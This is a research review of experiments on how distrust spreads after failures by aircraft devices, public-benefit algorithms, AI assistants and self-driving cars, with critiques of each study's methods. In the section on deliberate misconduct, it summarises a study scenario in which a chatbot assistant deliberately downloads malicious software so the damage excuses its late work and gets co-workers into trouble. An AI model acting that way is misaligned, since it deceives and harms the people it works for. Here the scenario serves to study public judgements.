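Winter, Rice and Reid call it "to some extent, illogical" for passengers to presume that the failed component is related to the others, but the same airline maintains all the devices on an aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, says passengers trust mechanics, dispatchers and controllers as well as equipment built and maintained to exacting standards. If a passenger's trust in the landing gear is mostly trust in the people who inspect it, a visible fault in another device is relevant evidence about the landing gear.

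How relevant one device's fault is to another's reliability depends on how common poor maintenance is and how many more faults it causes. Suppose airlines neglect 5% of their aircraft, and neglect makes every fault ten times as likely. When an aircraft's oxygen masks drop by mistake, the chance that it is neglected rises from 5% to 34%. If landing gear fails on one flight in a million in well-kept aircraft, the expected failure rate of this aircraft's landing gear rises from about 1.5 to 4.1 per million flights.

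On these invented figures, the passenger is right to think that the landing gear has become almost three times as likely to fail, but it will still work on all but about four flights in a million. The trust scale does not specify which of these facts to consider, so a person who thinks about relative risk could reasonably lower her rating by a point or two, while a person who thinks about the probability of a safe landing should hardly change it.

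The fault may also be weaker evidence of poor maintenance than this suggests. Masks that drop unnecessarily may have a design or software fault that no mechanic could have prevented, and airlines may inspect landing gear more strictly than cabin equipment. Similarly, a faulty fuel sensor in a rental car may be little evidence of bad brakes, though a company that rents out a car with a broken warning light may be careless about other things.

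Rice and colleagues recommend teaching operators which systems depend on one another so they can judge each failure individually. This advice is reasonable for pilots, but passengers lack the training and cannot inspect the aircraft.

Poor maintenance does not easily explain why a pilot's error lowers trust in the flaps. A passenger might reason that an airline with careless pilots probably has careless mechanics, but this inference is less direct, so the error should lower trust less than a mask failure does. Yet the Americans' trust in devices fell almost as much after the pilot's error as after the mask failure.

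Distrust also spreads between airlines. In *Consumer Trust Ratings After an Airline Accident* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2015), 402 people from India and the United States read about either the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 or a flight that landed safely, then rated seven airlines. The Americans' trust fell by about 1.5 standard deviations for Air France, 0.8 for the Brazilian airline TAM and 0.5 for the Korean airline Asiana, which gives spillover ratios of about 0.6 for TAM and 0.3 for Asiana. These ratios may not be typical, because the researchers report the correlations only for airlines where feelings helped to explain the loss of trust.

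A passenger who blamed the crash on Air France's maintenance would have little reason to doubt Asiana, because Air France's mechanics do not maintain all of Asiana's aircraft. But the scenario did not include the cause of the crash, and airlines fly many of the same aircraft models, so a passenger who suspected a fault in the model might have reason to doubt Asiana too.

Researchers could test the maintenance explanation by varying the cause of the mask failure. If passengers are reasoning about maintenance, a skipped inspection should reduce their trust in the landing gear more than a manufacturer's software error does. The software error should instead reduce their trust in the masks on other airlines' aircraft of the same model.

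## Scenario experiments comparing AI failures with human failures

The airline scenarios did not allow a fair comparison between reactions to a device's failure and a pilot's error, because the two events differed so much. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, kept the event the same and changed only who caused it. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. Some participants read that an algorithm made mistakes in a public service, and others read the same story about a person. Participants then judged how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar mistakes elsewhere. They thought the second algorithm was more likely to do so than the second person, a difference that Longoni and colleagues call algorithmic transference.

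### The same mistake by an algorithm or a person

In the first study, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had cut her home care from 56 to 32 hours a week without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, as in the original report, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) employed by the state of Kentucky was to make wrong disability benefits calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

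The difference is modest. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would expect more trouble in Kentucky about 60% of the time. Both averages are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so even participants who read about a human error had little confidence in Kentucky's staff.

The result held for other benefits and participants. A sample of 300 people, matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, read about errors in British welfare payments and made predictions about Social Security calculations in Arkansas. Their predictions averaged 4.81 for an algorithm and 4.30 for a person. Another 202 people, who had trained or worked in computing or high tech, read about false accusations of benefit fraud in Michigan and made predictions about their own state. Their predictions averaged 5.30 for an algorithm and 4.78 for a person. In the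 twelve studies for which Longoni and colleagues report averages, the gap between algorithm and person ranged from about half a point to one point.

However, the stories suit an algorithm better than a person. In the human version of the British story, a single poorly trained person pushes benefit claimants across the country into debt. Participants may picture the algorithm handling every claim in the state, but the person as one clerk among hundreds. One clerk's mistakes are weak evidence about a clerk in another state. A fairer test would compare the algorithm with a whole office of staff who follow the same rules.

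### Out-group homogeneity

People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Psychologists call this out-group homogeneity and have observed it for groups based on race, religion, nationality and profession. Longoni and colleagues propose that people treat AI systems as an out-group too, and therefore take one algorithm's failure as a sign of what other algorithms are like.

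They tested part of this explanation with 502 people, who read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had gotten most unemployment benefits calculations wrong. Participants rated the chance of wrong calculations in Arkansas at 5.44 for an algorithm and 4.77 for a person. They then rated how similar the algorithms or people doing such work across the country probably were, at 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In a mediation analysis, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in predicted errors, and the remainder was not statistically significant.

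The similarity ratings come close to measuring what participants believed about *c*, the chance that a shared cause has given two systems the same flaw, although they are not probabilities. The ratings fit the earlier finding by Nisbett and colleagues that people generalise further from one case when they think a group is uniform. But participants rated similarity after predicting errors in Arkansas, so some may have called algorithms alike to justify a pessimistic prediction.

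Longoni and colleagues also considered another explanation, that people may blame a clerk's mistake on a bad day but an algorithm's on something permanent, which is more likely to affect other algorithms. They found no sign that this explained the gap. However, they asked participants why the algorithm or person had carried out the task, for example from "intrinsic motivation" or for some outside reason. They did not ask why the calculations had gone wrong, so this explanation is still possible.

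The same participants took a test of 16 multiple-choice questions about AI and algorithms and got about 10 right on average, when guessing would have given about 5. Those with higher scores did not predict significantly fewer errors, and the gap between algorithms and people was no smaller among them. The technology workers had shown a similar gap. This is not so surprising, because a person can know how an algorithm learns from data without knowing whether Michigan and Arkansas buy theirs from the same company.

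It is also unclear whether people generalize from one algorithm to others because they see algorithms as an out-group. In a separate survey of 300 people, participants rated how much human officials and algorithms belonged to the same group as themselves, giving officials 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86. But people may expect kettles to be alike simply because factories mass-produce them, not because kettles are an out-group. They may expect algorithms to be alike for a similar reason, since they know that companies copy software. Comparing algorithms with a human out-group, such as officials in a foreign country, would help to separate these explanations. If being an out-group is what matters, people should generalize from a foreign official's mistake about as much as from an algorithm's.

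### Telling people that the algorithms differ

If people generalise because they think algorithms are alike, telling them that algorithms differ should make them generalise less. Longoni and colleagues gave the Michigan story to 403 new participants. Half also read that states use different contractors to train their algorithms (or people), and that the results therefore have very little in common.

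| | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| No information about differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Told that they differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The information lowered the rating for algorithms by 0.64 points and barely changed the rating for people. (Longoni and colleagues write at one point that it raised the rating for algorithms, but their averages show a fall.) The remaining gap of 0.19 points was not statistically significant, but with about 100 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The information therefore clearly reduced transference but may not have eliminated it.

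This experiment is better evidence than the mediation analysis that perceived similarity matters, because the researchers changed similarity themselves. It also suggests that similarity has a smaller effect. In a separate check with 200 people, the information lowered the perceived similarity of algorithms by 2.7 points. If that produced the 0.64-point fall in predicted errors, each point of similarity corresponds to about 0.24 points of predicted error. The 1.14-point difference in similarity between algorithms and people in the earlier study would then explain about 0.27 points of that study's gap, or 40%, instead of the 72% that the mediation analysis suggests.

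The result also suggests that a general dislike of algorithms isn't the whole explanation, since people who simply dislike them should expect Arkansas's to fail no matter who built it. But participants read that it would be hard to put the algorithms in "one homogeneous group", which practically told them what to conclude. A government that mentioned only the different contractors might have less effect, and it would mislead people if the contractors had all built on the same model.

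The way people label the source of a failure may also matter. In another study, 299 people read about wrong unemployment calculations by an algorithm, a person or a brand. They rated the likelihood of errors by another algorithm at 5.14, by another person at 4.46 and by another brand at 4.21. Participants thought people had made most of the decisions at the brand. The lawyer might therefore worry less about her translation tool if she thought of the invented case as one company's mistake rather than an AI's.

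### Whether AI can learn from its mistakes

In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in different settings, in which AI errors again led to broader generalisation than comparable human errors. They explain the effect differently, attributing it to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors.

This belief more naturally explains why people would expect the same system to fail again than why they would expect other systems to fail. If Michigan's algorithm cannot learn, it will keep miscalculating benefits, but it doesn't follow that Arkansas's algorithm has the same fault. The argument could still work if people learn from one another's mistakes and algorithms don't. A clerk in Arkansas who hears about the mistakes in Michigan may take more care, while an algorithm there won't change. But the algorithm's owners can also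 hear about the mistakes, and they can correct every copy of a program at once.

The contractor experiment gives some reason to prefer the similarity account. Participants were told that the algorithms differed, but not whether any of them could learn, and the gap still shrank to a fraction of its size. If people generalised only because they thought algorithms could not learn, most of the gap should have remained. However, some participants may have taken different "capabilities" to include different abilities to learn. The two beliefs are also compatible, because someone who thinks that no AI can learn thinks that AI systems are alike in one important way.

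An experiment could test the two accounts against each other by telling some participants that the algorithms differ but cannot learn, and others that they are nearly identical but correct themselves after every audit. Dai and colleagues would predict more generalisation in the first group, while Longoni and colleagues would predict more in the second.

Stronger feelings about AI errors are a less likely explanation for why distrust spreads further after an algorithm fails than after a person does. *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, by Qin, Zhou and Zhong, reports an experiment with 250 people in which human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the errors were minor or severe. In the airline scenarios, people with stronger negative feelings about failures lost more trust in the other devices. If feelings also explained the difference between algorithms and people,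 distrust should spread further after human mistakes, but both sets of experiments found the opposite.

### Discomfort with technology and human oversight

Discomfort with technology does seem to affect the gap. In another of Longoni and colleagues' studies, 400 participants rated their agreement with five statements about technology, on a scale from 1 to 5, before reading the British welfare story. The average discomfort score was 3.41. Only participants who scored above about 3.2 expected significantly more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, and the gap grew with their discomfort.

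Longoni and colleagues present this as a limit on who shows the effect, but it also means that high ratings may reflect opinions participants already held rather than a reaction to the failure they read about. One of the five statements was that technology "always seems to fail at the worst possible time". A person who agrees with this probably expects Arkansas's algorithm to make mistakes whether or not she has read about a failure in Britain.

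In a study of 304 people, human oversight removed the gap between responses to AI failures and responses to human failures. Participants read that most of Michigan's disability benefits calculations had been wrong, then made a prediction about Ohio. The average prediction was 5.39 when an algorithm had failed and Ohio's algorithm would make the final decision, compared with 4.60 when a person had failed and another person would decide. When an algorithm had failed but Ohio's algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, the average was 4.30, about the same as when only people were involved.

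Longoni and colleagues argue that adding a person stops people from seeing the system as part of an out-group. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the official to catch the algorithm's mistakes. They may have distrusted Ohio's algorithm as much as anyone else did while trusting the arrangement as a whole. Separate ratings of the algorithm and the official would show which explanation is right. The description may also have increased their trust, since participants read that the arrangement was "augmented intelligence" and enhances what human intelligence can do. Later work on digital government has adopted the out-group explanation and recommends setting points at which a person must step in, though this leaves open whether overseers catch errors.

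### Willingness to use public services

People often can't choose whether an algorithm or an official handles their claim, but they can choose not to apply. Three studies therefore asked participants how likely they would be to use a service in their own state after reading about mistakes elsewhere. The services were disability benefits, financial help for families and the handling of consumer complaints. Participants in the family study had a child under 18 or were expecting one. In the table, higher numbers mean more expected errors and less willingness to apply.

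| Service | Expected errors: algorithm | Expected errors: person | Unwillingness: algorithm | Unwillingness: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.77 | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Help for families | 5.24 | 4.24 | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 3.56 |

In all three studies, participants were less willing to apply when the failure and their own state's service involved an algorithm, but on average they still leaned towards applying for both kinds of benefit. Participants were only imagining that they needed help, and a family that has run out of money may apply whatever it thinks of the algorithm.

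In the researchers' mediation analyses, the errors people expected accounted for only 24 to 30% of the difference in willingness. The rest may come from a preference for dealing with a person, which people could have without hearing of any failure.

Another study, the only one of the 13 to measure trust, leaves the same uncertainty. Its 200 participants read that an algorithm or a person had failed in a county police department's work to prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust Rhode Island's police department if it used an algorithm or a person for this work. Their trust in the department averaged 2.52 out of 7 with an algorithm and 4.02 with a person. The errors participants expected account for about a quarter of this difference too. Many people would presumably be uneasy about using an algorithm for this work even if they thought it accurate.

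### More generalisation or too much

The main limit of these studies is that they compare algorithms with people, and not with a group that read about no failure. The gap between two ratings has two possible sources:

*gap = difference in what people expected beforehand + difference in how much the failure changed it*

In the Kentucky study, the gap was 0.48 points. If people would have rated algorithms and officials equally before reading the story, the failure caused the whole gap. But if they already rated algorithms 0.48 points more likely to make mistakes, the failure affected both ratings equally and there was no algorithmic transference. A group that read nothing about Arkansas could have shown how much of the gap already existed.

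In three of the later studies, Longoni and colleagues told all participants that 35 to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate on average, to make their prior expectations more equal. This helps somewhat, but the researchers did not specify who or what had made those calculations, so a participant who distrusted algorithms could assume that algorithms had made most of the errors.

The contractor experiment partly substitutes for the missing group. If information about differences only reduced generalisation, then generalisation had raised the rating for algorithms by at least 0.64 points. The same information hardly changed the rating for people, which suggests that participants had generalised little from the human failure. On this reading, algorithmic transference occurred in that experiment, and the result doesn't merely reflect a low opinion of algorithms. The reading would be wrong if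 mentioning contractors also made the algorithms sound more professional.

Whether people generalise too much is harder to tell, because it depends on the true error rates. As with the lawyer's paralegal and her chatbot, a participant who thinks two algorithms are more likely than two officials to share a flaw can show algorithmic transference without reasoning badly. The experiments can't show whether participants went beyond this, because a rating of 5.28 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. The wording also lets a literal-minded participant choose 7 every time, because any system that handles thousands of claims will almost certainly miscalculate some. Asking what percentage of claims Arkansas would get wrong would avoid both problems.

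Longoni and colleagues use "overgeneralize" in their subtitle, but in the article they say more cautiously that people draw these conclusions "perhaps unwarrantedly". They argue that government AI systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies either build their own or hire various contractors. That is a reasonable guess, but systems developed separately can still make the same errors, as language models from different companies do when they give the same wrong answers.

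One of Longoni and colleagues' examples shows how generalising can be sensible. Best Buy hired The Retail Equation, whose algorithm wrongly stopped many customers from returning goods, and customers later sued other retailers as well. The researchers suggest that transference may have harmed these retailers. But the headline of the news story they cite describes a software provider shared by Best Buy, Dick's Sporting Goods and other chains. A customer who knew this would have good reason to expect the same treatment at another of the provider's clients.

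### Deliberate misconduct

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, included the kind of comparison group that the transference studies lack, but they studied misconduct rather than errors. They tested for moral spillover, in which a moral judgement about one agent spreads to the group it belongs to.

In the first study, 720 people read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person, in an office with an important deadline. For some, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work, which got its co-workers into trouble. For the others, it followed standard procedure to download software it needed, and nothing went wrong. Participants rated how likely the assistant was to do various wrong things, such as breaking the law against instructions, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated chatbot assistants or human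 personal assistants in general.

The second study, with 684 people, used almost the same story but named the assistant Ezal, chosen because people in a pilot study found the name neither very human nor very machine-like. Participants rated AIs in general and humans in general, instead of only assistants. The table shows the average ratings of likely wrongdoing after the neutral story and after the misconduct story. The last column is the group's rise divided by the individual's rise, similar to the spillover ratio for trust.

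| | Individual | Whole group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.63 → 4.53 | 2.74 → 3.93 | 0.63 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 → 5.30 | 2.67 → 3.49 | 0.31 |
| AIs in general | 2.38 → 5.17 | 2.51 → 3.61 | 0.39 |
| Humans in general | 2.70 → 5.58 | 4.05 → 4.15 | 0.03 |

One AI's misconduct raised the rating for AIs in general by 1.1 points, while one person's misconduct hardly changed the rating for humans in general. The judgement spread to other AIs even when the AI had a name. A generally darker mood does not explain the result, because every participant in the second study rated both groups, and the difference remained when the researchers accounted for ratings of the other group.

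Manoli and colleagues describe this as a double standard in which people judge AIs more harshly than they judge humans. The change in the ratings fits that description, but their level does not. Even after reading about an AI's sabotage, participants rated AIs in general as less likely to do wrong (3.61) than they rated humans in general after reading about a person's sabotage (4.15).

It could be reasonable for people's views of AIs to change more than their views of humans, because they know far more about humans. If someone has heard of three AI assistants, none of which misbehaved, and then hears of one that did, the share that misbehaved rises from zero to one in four. If she has known 1,000 people and 200 of them have done something comparable, one more case raises the share from 20.0% to 20.1%. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people may lack the experience to have stable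 moral views of AI. They also suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, but they did not test either explanation.

Office assistants may also be more representative of AIs than of humans, because "humans in general" includes children, farmers and retired people. The first study made a closer comparison, between chatbot assistants and human assistants, and found no significant difference in how far the judgement spread to the group. But the rating rose by 1.19 points for chatbot assistants and 0.82 for human ones, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about three-quarters of a point. The second study changed the name, the breadth of the groups and the number of groups each participant rated, so we can't tell which of these changes made the difference clearer.

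The first study's results for the individual assistants also contain a contradiction. Manoli and colleagues write that the misconduct raised the rating of likely wrongdoing more for the chatbot than for the person, but the averages they report rose by 1.90 points for the chatbot and 2.63 for the person. If those averages are right, the ratio for how far the judgement spread was 0.63 for chatbots, twice the 0.31 for people. If the two averages after misconduct were swapped by mistake, both ratios are about 0.44.

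The averages are more likely to be right, because participants' belief that the assistant would do good things also fell more for the person than for the chatbot. In the second study, participants also rated the human Ezal more likely to do wrong than the AI Ezal. If the averages are right, they can be explained without Manoli and colleagues' suggestion that people treat an unnamed chatbot more harshly than a person but a named AI more leniently. People would have judged the individual human at least as harshly as the AI in both studies, which fits Qin and colleagues' finding that human errors provoke stronger emotions.

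None of these ratings measures trust. In Lee and See's terms, a belief that AIs are likely to break rules concerns purpose more than performance, and people can judge the two differently. The lawyer might think that an AI system could sabotage an employer and still rely on her translation tool, because she can't see what it would gain by mistranslating a contract. Researchers could test whether moral spillover changes what people use by following the sabotage story with a real task and offering participants help from a different company's assistant.

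## Experiments in which people work with AI assistants

Researchers have also had people bet on an AI's answers, hand tasks over to it and choose whether to keep using it. These experiments show more directly whether distrust changes what people do than studies in which people read about an AI's failure but don't have to decide whether to use another AI.

Distrust can spread between tasks that one assistant does, or from one assistant to another, and discussions of AI failures often don't distinguish the two. If a lawyer stops using her chatbot to draft letters because it invented a case, her distrust has spread between tasks. If she hesitates to use another company's translation tool, it has spread between assistants. There is much more evidence about distrust spreading between tasks, but it is a poor substitute for evidence about distrust spreading between assistants. A chatbot often uses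 the same model for everything it does, so its errors at one task are usually better evidence about its other tasks than about a rival's product.

### From one assistant to another

Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, ran a survey-based experiment in which participants worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks, such as making forecasts and sorting things into categories. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. This is consistent with the pull-down effect in gauge tasks and algorithmic transference in scenario experiments.

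Richardson and colleagues explain the spread by "human-AI collective efficacy", a person's belief in what people and AI can achieve together. This differs from the idea that people generalise because algorithms seem alike. Someone may think that two algorithms have nothing in common and still conclude from a bad experience with one that she doesn't work well with algorithms. That can be sensible. If a chatbot gave poor answers partly because her instructions were vague, she will probably get poor answers from other chatbots too. It is less sensible if the algorithm made bad forecasts that she did nothing to cause.

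The two explanations suggest different remedies. In the experiment on state benefits by Longoni and colleagues, people generalised less after reading that different contractors had trained the algorithms. That information would not much help someone who doubts her own ability to work with AI, but a success with any algorithm might. Participants may also have seen the algorithms as related, since they met all of them in one survey and could reasonably have suspected that the same researchers had built them.

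Another experiment found less spread from one chatbot to AI in general. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, by Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, compared people who had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 with people who had no conversation with it. The study had 220 participants and took place in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. The result in the title suggests that what people learned from one chatbot did not extend to AI as a whole. However, the researchers varied whether people used the chatbot, not whether it failed, and an ordinary conversation gives people less reason to change their view of AI than a serious error does.

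None of the experiments described here had people use two named commercial assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. This is a large gap, because most assistants that people choose between are commercial products with familiar names. Names could help confine distrust to the product that failed. In one of Longoni and colleagues' studies, people expected fewer errors from a second brand after one brand failed than from a second algorithm after one algorithm failed.

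Rival chatbots also differ from cockpit gauges in that a user can replace one chatbot with another. If ChatGPT makes a serious mistake, a user may trust Gemini a little less but use it more, because she gives it the work that ChatGPT used to do. The spillover ratio would then be positive for trust and negative for use. Researchers could test for this by having people use both products for several weeks, making one produce errors for half the participants, and recording how much participants trust each product and how many tasks they give it.

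### From one task to another

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to test whether distrust carries over from one task to another. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers.

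For the control group, the AI was usually more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Another group saw the same kind of answers, except that answers 11 through 15 were all wrong although the AI was at least 70% confident in them. This group bet an average of 5 cents and was right about the AI's answers 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group.

In a further version, the questions mixed trivia and maths, and the confident errors occurred in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents in the other, about 56% as much. Distrust therefore spread from one subject to the other, but participants still distinguished between them.

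The bets measure trust in the AI's answers only indirectly, because participants were betting on their own judgement of each answer. Someone who was sure the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. A lower bet mainly shows that a participant was less sure she could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, probably because she no longer believed its confidence figures. The same AI produced these figures for both subjects, so it was reasonable to doubt them in trivia after they had been misleading in maths.

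It is harder to say whether the doubt lasted too long. In a test that varied the number of confident errors, people who had seen five were still betting only 5.3 cents on average after the fortieth question, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. Dhuliawala and colleagues regard this as very slow recovery, but the AI's record on confident answers makes it look more reasonable. We can calculate from the way they generated the answers that each of these participants would see about 19 answers with a confidence of 70% or more during the game, and that about 14 of them (74%) would be right. Before the five errors, every such answer had been right, so these participants had good reason to keep their bets lower afterward.

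This defence does not work for the subject without the confident errors, where answers with such high confidence were always right. A participant who kept a separate tally for each subject should have regained her trust in them fairly quickly. But the drop of 0.53 cents is a single figure for all the later questions, so it doesn't show whether she did.

Biswas and colleagues found that good impressions, as well as bad ones, carried over between one assistant's three tasks. Part of this pattern may come from people's general attitudes, since an optimist will give high estimates for every task whatever the assistant has just done. Starting estimates were 7 to 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point measure of people's general tendency to trust automation.

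The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, which provides better evidence that experience itself carried over, because a participant's attitudes could not determine whether she had just worked with the assistant on its best task or its worst. When the researchers left participants' own estimates out of the analysis, the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task did predict the starting estimate for the next one.

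The effect on use was probably small. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. By the researchers' figures, an otherwise undecided participant who ended a task with an estimate 10 points lower would be only about 1 to 2 percentage points less likely to let the assistant answer the first question of the next task. Several bad tasks in a row, or one task with a much worse result, could have a larger effect.

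*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) addresses whether people learn that an assistant is good at some things and bad at others.

The researchers found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence otherwise. This looks more like overgeneralisation than the carry-over between tasks in Biswas and colleagues' study, because people need some basis for a first estimate on a new task, but no longer need to guess once they have watched an AI do well at one thing and badly at another.

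### Why some errors spread further

In the betting game, wrong answers did little to reduce trust when the AI had stated low confidence in them. The control group saw about 18 wrong answers out of 60, all with a stated confidence of 55% or less, and its bets still rose during the game. The group with the five confident errors saw only three or four more wrong answers than the control group. The difference in bets therefore came mostly from the AI's stated confidence in its wrong answers rather than from their number.

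The difficulty of the task an AI fails at also affects trust. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people judge an AI's mistakes as they would judge a person's. Suppose a strong maths student gets 1% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones wrong, while a weak student gets 20% and 70% wrong. If a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, a mistake on a hard question raises the chance that she is weak from 50% to 70%. A mistake on an easy question raises it to 95%, and we should then expect her to do badly on other questions too.

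This reasoning works for an AI only if questions that are easy for people are also easy for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 questions from an international school maths test to ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model much weaker than current ones. It got 82% right, while the people who took the test got 67%, but it did about equally well on the questions that people found easy and hard, so a mistake on an easy question was no stronger evidence of low ability than a mistake on a hard one.

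In an experiment with about 800 people, each participant estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered a hard question correctly, saw its result on a different question, and then estimated again. A regression implies that estimates fell about 5 points further when ChatGPT had failed an easy question than when it had failed a hard one. The difference was larger after successes, when estimates rose about 13 points more for a hard question than for an easy one. When people made the same predictions about another person, the difference after failures was about 11 points, so the difficulty of a failed question affected estimates about ChatGPT less than estimates about people.

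Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Over 60 rounds, 117 participants gave each maths question to either a person or an AI and saw whether the answer was right. The AI got 66% of both the easy and the hard questions right, while people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard questions.

| How the researchers presented the AI | Chose the best policy | Chose the AI for everything |
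|---|---|---|
| With a name and human-like behaviour | 55% | 34% |
| As a "black box" | 73% | 15% |

In this experiment, participants carried too much trust from one task to another, rather than too much distrust. After 60 rounds, a third of those who saw the human-like AI still wanted to use it for everything, apparently because they inferred from its success on hard questions that it must be good at easy ones. Presenting the AI as a machine reduced this tendency. Making an assistant seem human may therefore encourage users to judge all its abilities together, but each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

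The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Staff had checked all of Dewey's prepared answers, so when it failed, it gave a good answer to the wrong question. The researchers showed 905 parents and people hoping to become parents five real conversations with Dewey. The first three were useful and the last two were useless. Half the participants saw useless answers based on misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have made, and the other half saw stranger errors. For example, when a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, a reasonable error was to explain where to install the seat, and a strange one was to recommend baby food.

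Although other parents had rated the two kinds of error as equally useless, the strange errors reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. When participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey, but this difference is based on only about 21 users in total.

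Dreyfuss and Raux consider these reactions mistaken, because Dewey doesn't judge similarity as people do and most of its answers are useful. But a parent who doesn't know how Dewey matches questions to answers can't tell that a strange error means no more than a reasonable one. The errors that reduce trust the most may also do the least harm, because they are easy to notice. Anyone who asks about car seats will notice an answer about baby food, but a lawyer might mistake an invented court case for a real one and cite it in a brief.

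None of this shows that distrust caused by strange errors spreads further to other assistants. The parents who turned away from Dewey could choose only the articles. If the researchers had also offered another company's chatbot, they could have learned whether the errors damaged trust in Dewey alone or in chatbots more generally.

### Human errors and word of mouth

In the airline scenarios, a pilot's error lowered trust in the aircraft's devices. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) did not detect a similar drop in trust in an AI that checked a human expert's work when the expert made mistakes. They showed 166 people a video of a technician who made either two mistakes or none while scanning a patient's leg for blood clots. Depending on the group, he checked his work against a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or had an AI monitor him throughout. He corrected every mistake, and the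 AI made none. The researchers combined the results with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising.

Across both studies, the expert's mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the expert. General trust, for instance, averaged 68 out of 100 after mistakes and 79 without them. Among the 219 participants whose expert worked with an AI, the mistakes did not significantly affect any of the three ratings of trust in the AI. The researchers did not test whether the mistakes lowered ratings of the expert significantly more than ratings of the AI.

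Participants in the medical study had just watched the AI catch the technician's mistakes, which gave them a reason to trust it, whereas the imaginary aircraft passengers had no new evidence that the flaps worked. The AI's average trustworthiness rating was slightly higher when the technician made mistakes (5.2 out of 7) than when there were none (4.9). To test whether a person's error affects trust in an AI that has done nothing, researchers would need an AI that is present but plays no part in the correction. They could also reverse the roles, so that the AI makes the mistakes and the expert catches them.

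People can also come to distrust an AI because of what others tell them about it. Listening to a colleague who has seen errors that you have not is reasonable. But if three colleagues describe the same invented case, they are reporting one failure, and a listener who counts it three times will lose too much trust. The story may also lose detail as people repeat it. A colleague of the lawyer may hear only that "the AI" made up a case, so she couldn't limit her doubts to the product that did it.

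## Public opinion and use after widely reported AI failures

National news of an AI failure reaches millions of people, including many who have never used the product that failed. If distrust spreads as it does in experiments, people should also trust and use other companies' products less. Self-driving cars are the best case for checking this because several companies have run similar services and the date of each crash is known. Public opinion of self-driving cars worsened after a death in 2018, but after another serious crash in 2023, the main rival of the company responsible went on to carry many times more passengers than before.

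### The Uber crash of March 2018

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. AAA, the American motoring association, surveyed drivers less than three weeks later. Its *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports that 73% said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in late 2017. Among millennials the share rose from 49% to 64%.

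AAA surveyed 1,014 people, with a margin of error of 4 points, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*. If the earlier survey was about as large, the true rise was probably between 4 and 16 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. But answers to this question also change a lot at other times. The table combines AAA figures from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, Teslarati (2024) and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

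| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the Uber crash | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | about 60% |

Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, so a 10-point change is not unusual for this series. It is also hard to tell when opinion recovered. Fewer people were afraid in 2024 than just after the Uber crash, but the share who would trust a self-driving car had also fallen, from 20% in April 2018 to 9%. The share giving neither answer had grown from 7% to about 25%, perhaps because AAA had changed how it offered that option.

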